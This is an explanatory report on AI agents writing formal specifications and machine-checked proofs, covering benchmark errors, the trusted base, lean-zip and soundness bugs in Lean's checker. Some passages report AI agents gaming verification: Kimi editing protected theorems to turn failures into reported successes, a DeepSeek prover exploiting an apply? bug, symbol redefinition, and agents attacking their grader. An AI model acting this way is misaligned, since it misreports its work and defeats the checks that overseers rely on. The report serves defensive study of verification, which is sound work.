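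Vacuity and contradiction are logical faults, so an agent can prove that they are present without knowing what the user wants. It can state "no array meets this precondition" or "no program meets these postconditions" as a theorem, and a checker can confirm the proof. Someone has to request this test, because a checker will accept a correct proof of a vacuous theorem.

A checker can't detect that a specification is too weak, or that it is precise but wrong, because both faults depend on what the user meant. That intention exists in the user's head or in an English sentence, and a checker works only with formal statements. Writing the intention down formally produces another specification, which may have the same faults. Some intentions, such as not harming people in the physical world, are hard to formalize at all.

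A weak specification can sometimes be detected because it allows several answers for one input. The array program's two postconditions together allow only one answer, but without the requirement that the result be in the array, the other allows any number at least as large as the largest element. However, the author may have intended to allow several answers, as with the scheduler that may run any ready thread.

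### Specifications that agents draft

An agent specifying existing software can use the software's code, documentation and tests. The code is the most detailed source, but a specification taken from it describes whatever the code does, including its bugs.

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Claude Code wrote. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters. The list omits `n`, so the function rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When a model derived a specification from this function's code, it included the 16 characters as a requirement, so the bug counted as correct behaviour under that specification.

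FM-Agent, built by Ding and colleagues, writes a function's specification mainly from how the rest of the program uses the function. It starts with the program's entry functions and works down through the functions they call. For each call, a language model notes what the caller guarantees beforehand and what it relies on afterwards. From these notes, the documentation and the function's own code, the model writes a precondition and a postcondition. Because the compiler must recognise every reserved word, the specification now requires that, and the shortcut violates it.

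When a function has several callers, the basic rule is to join their preconditions with "or" and their postconditions with "and". Taken literally, this can produce a contradictory specification. Suppose a function returns the sign of a number. One caller passes only positive numbers and relies on the result being 1, while another passes only negative numbers and relies on −1. The combined postcondition would require the result to be both 1 and −1. Ding and colleagues say the rule is only illustrative, and that a model merges the conditions and resolves conflicts.

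FM-Agent's specifications are in English, and a language model judges whether the code meets them, without producing a machine-checked proof. Ding and colleagues don't claim that FM-Agent is sound, so a function may contain a bug even if FM-Agent finds none.

FM-Agent checks each suspected bug by running the software. A model writes up to ten test cases, and FM-Agent reports the bug only if one of them triggers it. In about two days it found 522 new bugs in four AI-written systems totaling 277,000 lines of code. The C compiler had 339 of them. To confirm wrong output from the compiler, FM-Agent compiled the same test program with GCC, an established compiler, and compared the results. For software with no such counterpart, the expected result came from FM-Agent's own specification, so a mistake in the specification could have counted as a bug in the code.

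A simpler version of FM-Agent, which derived specifications from the code alone, found only 57 bugs in the compiler. But it also omitted the step-by-step reasoning about the code, so the comparison doesn't show how much information from the callers helped.

In Lean Squad, an automated workflow from GitHub, agents study a codebase, write specifications and produce machine-checked proofs in Lean with almost no human involvement. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems across three codebases, and real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is hard to interpret, because the agents chose what to prove and Lean accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones. The autopilot bugs are better evidence that some of the specifications were useful, because a specification that merely restated the faulty code would not have exposed them.

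### Proving that a specification is faulty

When an agent can't prove that a program meets its specification, it can often find out why by trying to prove that it doesn't. One input on which the program violates the specification shows that no proof exists. Someone must then decide whether to change the program or the specification.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark that tests whether agents can write and verify whole software projects. It contains 43 projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications. For projects that began in Python, a model drafted English specifications from the documentation and tests, people reviewed them, and the model translated the approved ones into Lean. Other projects already had formal specifications in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, which only needed translation. People reviewed the results in every case.

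Ye and colleagues expected some errors to survive review, so they let agents submit a proof that a task was impossible. This *audit mechanism* depends on how Vero writes its specifications. Each one is a condition on an arbitrary implementation, not a statement about one particular program, so an agent can prove facts about all possible implementations. The audit accepts proofs of three kinds of statement:

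1. The reference implementation fails to satisfy all the specifications together.
2. There is a specification that no implementation can satisfy.
3. There is a group of specifications that no single implementation can satisfy together, although for each one separately some implementation exists.

One conflict of the third kind concerned Base64, which writes binary data as text and uses "=" as padding. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding, while another required the same function to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, a range that includes "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict, and GPT-5.5 proved it with essentially one line of arithmetic.

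Another group of specifications concerned sorted lists of keys. The author had not required the function that compares two keys to behave sensibly, so an agent supplied one that gives the same answer for every pair. With that function, no implementation could meet the specifications.

The audit found 38 defective specifications in nine of the projects, or about 1.4 per cent of the total. Most were mistranslations or lacked a necessary condition. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and OpenAI's Codex found 30. People checked every case against the original software. The first attempt to fix four specifications about counting bits was also wrong, and one of the two auditing agents rejected it.

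Every proof that the audit accepts shows that some program fails a specification or a set of them. The audit can therefore expose a contradictory specification, or one that is precise but wrong if the reference program does what the user wanted. It can't expose a vacuous specification, because every program meets one. To test for vacuity, an agent has to produce an input that meets the precondition. For the faulty precondition about distinct elements, the agent would find that no non-empty array qualifies. The audit also misses weak specifications, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish that a specification is correct or complete.

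### Half the reference answers were wrong

*CLEVER* (2025) presents a benchmark of 161 short programming problems that directly tests specification writing. For each problem, an agent reads an English description, writes a specification in Lean, and proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification. The agent must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed the whole task for one problem.

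*VERINA* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objected that this scoring assumes the hidden specifications are sound and complete. The objection was justified. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents on all 161 problems: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open model Kimi K2.5. If an agent couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, it had to explain whether one was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the description.

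Claude's explanations revealed errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues sent the findings to the benchmark's developers, who accepted all of them.

In 48 of the 80, the error was a common slip in writing Lean. The most frequent kind, in 15 problems, was an "and" where the author needed "if … then". For the array program, the bound should be:

*for every natural number k: if k < n, then m ≥ a[k]*

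With the slip, it becomes:

*for every natural number k: k < n and m ≥ a[k]*

This requires every natural number to be less than n, so no program can satisfy it. The opposite mistake makes a specification too weak. Suppose someone writes membership as "there is a k such that, if k < n, then m = a[k]". This is true of any m, because choosing k = n makes k < n false, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Each version differs from the correct one by a single connective, so a reader can easily miss the mistake.

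Many of the other errors were misreadings of the English description. Two more problems were unusable because completing them depended on unsolved questions in mathematics, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence.

Over three rounds, Claude wrote specifications that it judged faithful to the description for 159 problems, but it proved only 67 of them equivalent to the reference. Faulty references account for most of the gap. For 13 problems, however, the reference was sound and Claude had chosen a different, equally defensible reading. The readings most often differed on edge cases. Asked for the largest element of an array, for example, one author might forbid empty arrays, while another might require a special answer for them. In the last round, Claude listed up to four readings of each problem it had not yet matched. Of its 290 attempts, 15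 matched the reference.

Claude completed 59 problems from start to finish by the benchmark's own standard, with a newer model and more time than the systems in the original evaluation. When it could use its own specifications instead, it wrote and verified programs for 151 of the 157 feasible problems. The 151, like the 159, depends on Claude's judgement that its specifications were faithful. Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements, but the benchmark's creators did not confirm them. The finding of 80 errors is more secure because the creators confirmed those errors.

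The study also measured how often attempting a proof reveals a faulty specification. Claude tried to write and verify a program for each of 81 problems, the 80 with faulty references and one that relied on a faulty helper definition. It noticed the fault in 44 cases and proved a program correct against the faulty specification in 34. It completed the proof more often when the fault had weakened the specification (13 of 17 problems) than when it had not (21 of 64).

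### Testing a specification before relying on it

The simplest test is to run the specification on examples. The user supplies inputs with right and wrong answers, and a tool checks that the specification accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. For the array 3, 8, 5, the specification should accept 8 and reject 3 and 9. The version without membership accepts 9, the vacuous version accepts anything, and the contradictory version rejects 8. In the share-price example, the right answer for 3, −8, 5 is −8, which shows that the specification is precise but wrong. Examples can expose all four faults, but only if someone thinks of the examples that reveal them.

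Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier test of the CLEVER specifications that used automatically generated cases. It flagged 18 of the 161 as defective, 16 of them because their postconditions were too weak. The agents found more than four times as many faults. Such testing is difficult partly because *CLEVER* deliberately uses statements that Lean can't settle by computation alone, so checking even one example may require a proof.

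*Mutation testing* changes the program instead. A tool introduces a small bug and tries to prove that the altered program, called a mutant, still meets the specification. Suppose the mutant sets *m* to a[i] + 1 where the original sets it to a[i]. Leaving overflow aside, the mutant still satisfies the bound, so it passes if the specification doesn't require membership. Every mutant passes a vacuous specification. The method doesn't help with a specification that is precise but wrong, because mutants fail it as they should. It isn't needed for a contradictory specification, because the original program already fails.

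Wu and colleagues tested AI-written hardware assertions this way and found that the assertions from a single run caught at most 12 per cent of the planted bugs. A surviving mutant doesn't always indicate a problem, because some changes make no difference that a user would care about.

A third test is to have two authors write specifications independently and then prove them equivalent, as the CLEVER benchmark requires. This can catch any of the four faults, as long as only one author has made the mistake. On the 81 faulty problems, GPT-5.4 identified 72 faults by comparing specifications and 41 by trying to verify programs, while Kimi identified 55 and 39. Sosso and colleagues compiled the list of faults from Claude's work, so the figures leave out any fault that Claude missed. GPT-5.4 also reported faults in eight of the 80 problems listed as sound in the audit, though five of the eight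 had two defensible readings.

Proving two specifications equivalent doesn't reveal an error they share. On one problem, GPT-5.4's specification contained the same error as the human reference, and the agent proved them equivalent. The agent found the error in a later round, when it also had test cases.

The benchmark's equivalence theorem also has a loophole. It requires that a program meet one specification on every input if and only if it meets the other on every input. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true even when the two are otherwise unrelated. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

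People still have to decide what they want, so human review is the only direct check for a specification that is precise but wrong. However, it doesn't reliably catch mistakes. Half of the human-written CLEVER references were faulty, and agents found 38 defects in Vero specifications that people had already reviewed. The true number is probably higher, because the audit that found those defects can't detect weak specifications.

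Reviewers may do better with a concrete case. They can easily answer the question "For 3, −8, 5, do you want 5 or −8?", but it is hard to see from a page of logic that a specification ignores large negative numbers. An agent can produce such questions by writing several readings of a request and searching for an input on which they give different results. Sosso and colleagues recommend a similar step for future benchmarks, in which a model finds and resolves the ambiguities in a description before scoring.

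### When one agent writes both the specification and the code

If one agent writes both the program and its specification, it may misread the request and put the same mistake in each. The proof then succeeds without revealing the mistake. An agent can also make a difficult proof easier by weakening the specification. In early runs on CLEVER, Kimi often changed parts of the file that it had been told to leave alone. It added assumptions to theorems or rewrote fixed specifications, and some of these changes turned failures into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then changed the harness to restore the original text and prompt the agent to continue.

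One answer is to have separate agents write the specification and the program. The first agent writes the specification from the user's request without seeing any code, and the user approves it. The second then writes the program and the proof but can't change the specification. To enforce that restriction, Vero's grader takes only the sections that the agent was allowed to write and inserts them into a clean copy of the project before checking anything.

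Protecting the text of the specification isn't enough, because an agent might change what the words in it mean. Ye and colleagues give the example of an agent that redefines ≤ for floating-point numbers so that it is true of every pair. Any requirement that one such number be at most another then becomes trivial to prove, although nobody has edited the requirement. The grader uses fixed rules and a language model to look for such definitions.

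Separation also doesn't guarantee independence. Two agents running on the same model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and even GPT-5.4 and a human author once made the same error.

Separation also does not make a weak specification stronger. The agent that writes the code can still look for the easiest program the specification allows. One Vero project solves the assignment problem, which is to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient but complicated method, and no agent proved more than 12 of the project's 19 specifications for it. When agents could write their own program, three of the four set-ups replaced the method with one that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19. The specifications did not cover running time, so they allowed the new program, which always gives the right answer but would have more than two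 quintillion assignments to try with 20 workers and 20 jobs.

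## What must be trusted besides the proof

A program may misbehave even if its specification states exactly what the user wants and a checker has accepted the proof. Several layers of software lie between the theorem and the running program, and the hardware lies beneath them. Any layer that nobody has proved correct belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work for the theorem to hold for the real system.

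### The layers under a theorem

Suppose an agent writes the program that finds the largest element of an array in Lean and proves both postconditions. A user then compiles the program and runs it on a server. She depends on at least six layers:

| Layer | What it does | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accepts or rejects the finished proof | Accept a proof of a false statement |
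| Front end | Translates the text people read into the logical terms that the checker examines | Give the checker a different statement from the one on the screen |
| Compiler | Turns the program into machine code | Produce code that returns a different answer from the program in the proof |
| Language runtime | Allocates memory and reads files for the compiled program | Corrupt memory or crash, even if the program is correct |
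| Operating system | Gives the program its memory and keeps other programs out of it | Let another program change the array while the loop runs |
| Hardware description | States what each machine instruction does | Differ from the real chip, as a description that omits speculative execution does |

The logic that the checker relies on must also be consistent, meaning that it can't prove both a statement and its opposite. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that consistency is a strong enough assumption for safety properties. If a program were proved safe but broke its rule, one could prove the violation in the same logic by calculating the faulty run step by step, so the logic would be inconsistent. Proofs of liveness properties, such as that a program always finishes, need the stronger assumption that whatever the logic proves is true.

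The front end must also be trusted, though it is easy to overlook. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes + mean multiplication for natural numbers, and the second states that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts the theorem, since 1 × 0 is 0, and displays it as 1 + 0 = 0. The checker has made no mistake, but anyone who reads only the theorem will misunderstand it.

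If the program is in another language, the translator must also be trusted. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a system that converts cryptographic Rust code into Lean, where AI provers write the proofs. They say that AI output cannot compromise soundness, because Lean checks every proof. This is true of the AI provers as long as Lean's checker works, but the translation tools must still be trusted. If a translator mishandled an overflow, Lean would correctly check a proof about a function that the Rust code doesn't compute.

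Automated program verifiers such as Dafny put a logic solver in the trusted base instead of a small checker. The verifier uses the solver to search for values that would make a proof obligation false, and counts the obligation as proved if the solver reports that none exist. Solvers are large programs, and they have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in cvc5, a solver used to verify the programs behind zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique. A misplaced overflow check could make such a verification invalid. The company fixed the bug, which it had found while testing its own verifier.

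Compiled Lean code requires more trust than Lean proofs do. In the discussion that Rute started, another Lean user, Niels Voss, explained that many Lean functions have two versions. Proofs refer to a logical definition, while the compiled program runs a faster replacement, often written in C++. Anyone who runs the program must trust that the two agree. Lean has hundreds of these pairs and doesn't record which ones a program depends on, although it does record this for axioms.

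The security company Trail of Bits found a Lean function for extracting part of a string whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. One could therefore prove that a program prints nothing in this case, even though it would print the whole string when run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* says that Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

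A verified compiler can shrink this part of the trusted base. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, so that Lean projects can build on its proofs. Lean programs compile to C, and CompCert could in principle compile that C code. The translation from Lean to C and the runtime would still have to be trusted.

Even if every layer has a proof, the physical machine may not behave as the proofs assume. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* describes a safety proof as a proof about a model of execution. Testing and measurement are needed to check whether the machine behaves like the model.

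### lean-zip

The best recent test of where verified software fails is on lean-zip, the AI-written version of the zlib compression library. Ten agents wrote the library in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of their main theorems is:

*For every array of bytes d smaller than 1 gigabyte (1,024³ bytes) and every compression level k: decompressing compress(d, k) succeeds and returns d.*

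In April 2026, the verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the library, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. He had also removed the optional links to the original C library, leaving only Lean code.

The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. It also used tools that detect memory errors as a program runs. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other bugs, both outside the code that the theorems cover.

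The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it calculated that sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime would then reserve only 23 bytes but let the program read any amount of a file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, and so in every compiled Lean program that used such arrays.

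The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader. It tried to allocate as much memory as the file's header specified, without comparing that number with the size of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the header first. The agents had proved no theorems about the archive reader.

Both bugs depend on the same unchecked number. If someone had specified and proved that the archive reader rejects impossible sizes, lean-zip would also have been safe from the ZIP file that triggered the runtime bug, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to that bug.

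The absence of memory faults in lean-zip's own code is weak evidence about the theorem, because Lean is memory-safe and ordinary Lean code without any theorems would probably have passed too. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas fuzzers mostly supply damaged or malicious data. The tools checked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a wrong answer.

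Earlier tests of verified systems found bugs in similar places. In 2011, tests using a program generator called Csmith found no fault in CompCert's optimisation stage but did find bugs in its front end, which had no proof. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, mostly where proved code met unproved code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

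### How a set-up accepts a false proof

The bugs in lean-zip did not invalidate its theorem. A worse failure is *false acceptance*, in which the tools report success although nobody has proved the statement. It can happen through a gap in the proof, an extra assumption, a changed statement or a fault in the checker.

Proof assistants usually warn the user about gaps in a proof. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, as `Admitted` does in Rocq, and Lean tells the user when a theorem depends on it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug that suppressed this warning. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic, which searches for a useful lemma, could report success even though no theorem had gone through the checker.

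A prover from the AI company DeepSeek submitted such a proof in 2025. According to participants in Rute's discussion, it had probably learned the trick in training, which rewarded every accepted proof. Rute adds that Lean's standard re-checking tool at the time would not have caught the problem, because it checked the theorems in a file but not whether the expected theorem was among them.

An extra assumption is an axiom that the user did not agree to. In the crudest case, the agent assumes the statement it was supposed to prove. The tactic `native_decide` adds a subtler one. It settles a question by running compiled code and adds an axiom that the code's answer is right, so the theorem's trusted base then includes the whole compiler. Trail of Bits used this tactic and the faulty string function to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Ordinary evaluation showed that a certain substring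 was empty and compiled code showed that it wasn't, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's list of the theorem's axioms exposed the trick because it included the one from `native_decide`.

An agent can change a statement by editing its text or, as with Rute's plus sign, by redefining a symbol in it.

Careful harness rules can stop all of these. A fault in the checker is harder to handle, because the harness relies on the checker to identify valid proofs.

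### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps and added no axioms. Both Lean's checker and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey, accepted it.

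The proof was invalid. It exploited a *soundness bug* in Lean's proof checker, which its developers call the kernel. Such a bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers explain the cause in a post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the checker makes an internal copy of "list", specialised to trees, and works with the copy. A container type can declare a parameter that none of its fields use. The copy left out any unused parameter, so the checker never examined what the tree's definition had supplied for it.

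The disproof contained a malformed expression in that position, which treated a value of one type as if it belonged to an unrelated type. This expression led to a contradiction, which implied the negation of the conjecture.

Ordinary Lean code can't trigger this bug, because the front end examines the parameter and rejects the expression. But a Lean file may also contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean processes the file and can pass definitions straight to the checker.

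Nanoda did examine the parameter, but when an expression took a field out of a record, it didn't verify the name of the record's type, so it let the malformed expression through. Someone had designed, or an AI had found, a single expression that exploited both bugs. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

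The repair was quick:

- **About a week before the Lean report:** nanoda's bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported, received a fix. The disproof passed only the older version.
- **25 July:** Kumar published the disproof.
- **28 July:** Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released it the same day. (Lean FRO is the non-profit organisation that develops Lean.)
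- **2 August:** Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned a security mailing list. He wrote that no stable release had the fix yet, which the date of Lean 4.32.2 contradicts.
- **10 August:** Lean 4.33.0 appeared, with further repairs to the checker.

It took three days for someone to find the fault, even though the theorem was suspicious. If an agent had used the same bug to prove that a company's payment code never loses a transaction, people would have had less reason to look for a fault.

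### Searching for soundness bugs with AI

The Collatz bug was one of a series. Earlier in 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official checker. Stronger models soon found bugs in Lean's checker too. On 22 July, three days before the disproof, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, along with a possible sixth. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from 14 September, adds three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after using the company's internal models to attack the checker.

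One of the three came from a time-saving shortcut. The checker grouped expressions it had found equal, so if it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal without comparing them. They were equal, but the direct comparison sometimes fails to confirm a true equality. The checker could therefore give different answers to the same question, depending on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to prove a contradiction in two different ways.

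The second bug arose when the checker couldn't determine whether something was a proposition. The checker treated it as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the proof.

The third was in the runtime. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to determine when it can reuse the space. The 32-bit counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a carefully built proof could make the checker reuse memory it still needed and then accept a contradiction. The official checker depends on the runtime, so a fault there, several layers below the theorem in the table above, could undermine the theorem.

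Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic) that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too, and that another could turn up tomorrow. Lean's checker has built-in rules for complicated type definitions, including the nested ones that caused the Collatz bug. In Isabelle, code outside the checker builds such types out of simpler steps, and the checker verifies each step. If that code has a mistake, the checker normally rejects the definition. Tegmark's 300 lines of Python may be enough to check proofs in a simple logic, but a checker with convenient built-in features needs more code, which leaves more places for bugs.

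Lean FRO stresses that OpenAI's three bugs need a deliberately constructed input, and matter only to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. That is less reassuring for users of proof agents than for human teams working on their own code, because users of proof agents rely on the checker so that they don't have to trust the agent.

An agent can find such a bug without intending to deceive. Rute warns that a model may stumble on one in training and learn to use it. DeepSeek's prover probably did this with `apply?`. More capable agents may also attack the checking process on purpose. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* compares a proof checker to the grader in a test of AI agents, and notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked their grader first.

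### Checking again in a separate process

An agent's Lean file can run any code while Lean processes it, so the agent's code can run in the same process as the program that checks its proof. Exploiting Hulin's bug required running code in that process. According to Lean FRO's notes, a malicious metaprogram running there already has cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

Rute proposed a remedy in May 2025, based on two tools that volunteers had already built. It works roughly as follows:

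1. The user writes a reference file with the definitions and the statement to prove.
2. The agent submits its own file, and Lean processes it in isolation.
3. Lean exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run code.
4. A fresh process reads the data and finds the theorem by name. It confirms that the statement matches the reference and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. A checker goes through the proof from the beginning.

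Lean FRO launched Comparator, a tool of this kind, in June 2026. The procedure catches missing theorems, added axioms and altered statements, including the redefined plus sign. For the highest assurance, Voss recommended re-checking on a different machine, since a malicious file might tamper with the Lean installation.

Comparator doesn't help if the exported proof exploits a bug in the checker. Two of the five soundness bugs in the notes to Lean 4.33.0, including the Collatz bug, could get past Comparator.

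Bailey objected to Rute's plan because checking a large project from the beginning takes too long to do after every attempt in an AI training run. For a finished product, the delay is modest. One recent checker, kiota, checked the proofs for AWS's Cedar language in under three minutes and those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 37. A developer could use a fast check for drafts and the full procedure for the final proof, although a model trained on the fast check might still learn to exploit it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest available verification in training too.

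### How independent the other checkers are

A second checker offers protection if it doesn't share the faults of the first. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, which covers a Lean proof of about 17 million lines that no human could read, takes an optimistic view. Versions of Lean's checker exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The record from 2026 is mixed. This table shows how nanoda and lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, fared with four of the bugs in the official checker:

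| Bug in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unexamined parameter (Collatz) | Did not have it, but an older version accepted the disproof because of another bug | Had the same bug |
| Equality that depends on earlier comparisons | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Undetermined propositions | Accepted the same false proof | Probably did not have it |
| Overflowing counter | Unaffected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Uses Lean's runtime |

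In every case except the counter, either at least one of the two alternatives had a bug of its own or there is no complete record of how both performed. No single bug is known to have affected all three checkers.

Some of the overlap comes from reused code. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had ported that part from the official checker. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, the sonanoda checker began as a copy of nanoda, so agreement between those two is weak evidence. But the proposition bug shows that developers who write their code independently can still overlook the same case.

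Statistical independence also protects less against an adversary than against accidents. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a usable bug in each of two checkers. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds both bugs one time in a hundred and must then combine them in a single proof. But a model that is very good at finding such bugs raises both chances. The Collatz disproof shows that two unrelated bugs can be combined in one proof. According to the post-mortem, independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two separate bugs, but users must keep both checkers up to date.

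Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite that Lean FRO opened in April 2026, makes it easier to find faults that checkers share. It tests whether each checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. Developers turn newly found bugs into tests. One of these, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, comes from the Collatz disproof, and both the current official checker and nanoda now reject it.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a proof checker that its author wrote from scratch. Kiota recomputes certain facts supplied by an exported proof that a less cautious checker might take on trust. It rejected 95 of 97 invalid proofs and accepted 147 of 150 valid ones. In the other five cases it declined to give a verdict, which is the safe way to fail. These are good results, but the test suite can only cover the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of.

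### Proving the checker correct

The next step is to verify the checker itself, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes early work on this. It presents a checker written in Lean, so that people can prove theorems about it in Lean. It also formalizes Lean's logic and proves that parts of the checker follow that logic. The work exposed one soundness bug in Lean before the AI searches began.

Those proofs evidently didn't cover the part that lean4lean had ported from the official checker. The post-mortem describes the Collatz fault as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. A complete proof that the implementation follows the logic would have exposed it.

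Even a complete proof would have limits. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the proof would have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent or rely on a stronger logic. The verified checker would also need a compiler and a runtime. The overflowing counter could in principle mislead any checker that runs on Lean's runtime, even if the checker's source code had been proved correct. Lean also uses an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Since September 2026 it has required a newer version of that library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

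A verified checker written in Lean and an unverified one written in Rust therefore complement each other. The Lean checker is less likely to contain logical errors, and the Rust checker doesn't rely on Lean's runtime.

When someone finds a soundness bug in a proof checker, existing proofs are easy to recheck. Brossard, whose main concern is products that need formal proofs for security certification, advises organisations to run their stored proofs through the repaired checker. Valid proofs should pass again without changes, and any that relied on the bug should fail. A flaw in the specification is harder to recover from, since correcting it may require a new proof and sometimes a new program.

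## From single functions to whole repositories

Finding a proof gets harder as software grows, even with a correct specification and a sound checker. An agent that can verify almost any single function may fail on a small library, because the proofs in a library depend on one another.

### What grows with the size of a system

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso et al., 2026) gives the example of a short Rust function that checks whether a list is in ascending order and contains no value more than twice. The human-written proof uses 17 lemmas. One shows that if three neighbouring elements are equal, their value occurs at least three times. Another shows that in a sorted list without three equal neighbours, each value occurs at most twice. Both depend on a third lemma, which states that when two lists are joined, a value's count in the result is the sum of its counts in the two lists. Someone who starts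 with only the function has to think of that third lemma, which mentions neither sorting nor neighbours.

Larger projects have longer chains of dependencies. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these chains in 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects. On average, a theorem depends directly on about 12 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, or about 38 counting indirect dependencies. In about half of the theorems, the longest chain has at least five links.

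Invariants also cover more code. In the lock server described earlier, the invariant counts grants in transit as well as current holders, so all code that sends or receives a grant must preserve it. Each new operation needs a proof that it preserves the invariant. If the invariant is too weak for one operation, strengthening it means revisiting the proofs for all the others.

Concurrency multiplies the number of possible runs. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads can interleave in about 5.6 trillion. Checking each interleaving separately is infeasible, so a proof needs an invariant that holds after every step of every thread.

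Solver time is a further problem for projects that use automated program verifiers. Each definition and lemma in scope gives the logic solver more facts to combine, so a proof obligation that takes a second in a small file may time out in a large one. Developers limit this by hiding a function's definition from other modules and providing lemmas about it instead, which can confuse a model. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) found that in an operating-system project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat the hidden definitions as necessary when the lemmas were enough.

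### What the agent is given

*P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the agent writes only the proof, both the code and the proof, or the specification as well.

For benchmarks that supply the code, it also matters whether they supply the lemmas. Without them, the agent has to design the argument itself instead of filling in one step of an argument that an expert has already designed. An agent that also writes the code can choose an algorithm that is easy to verify, but each later change to the code may break finished proofs.

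### Single functions

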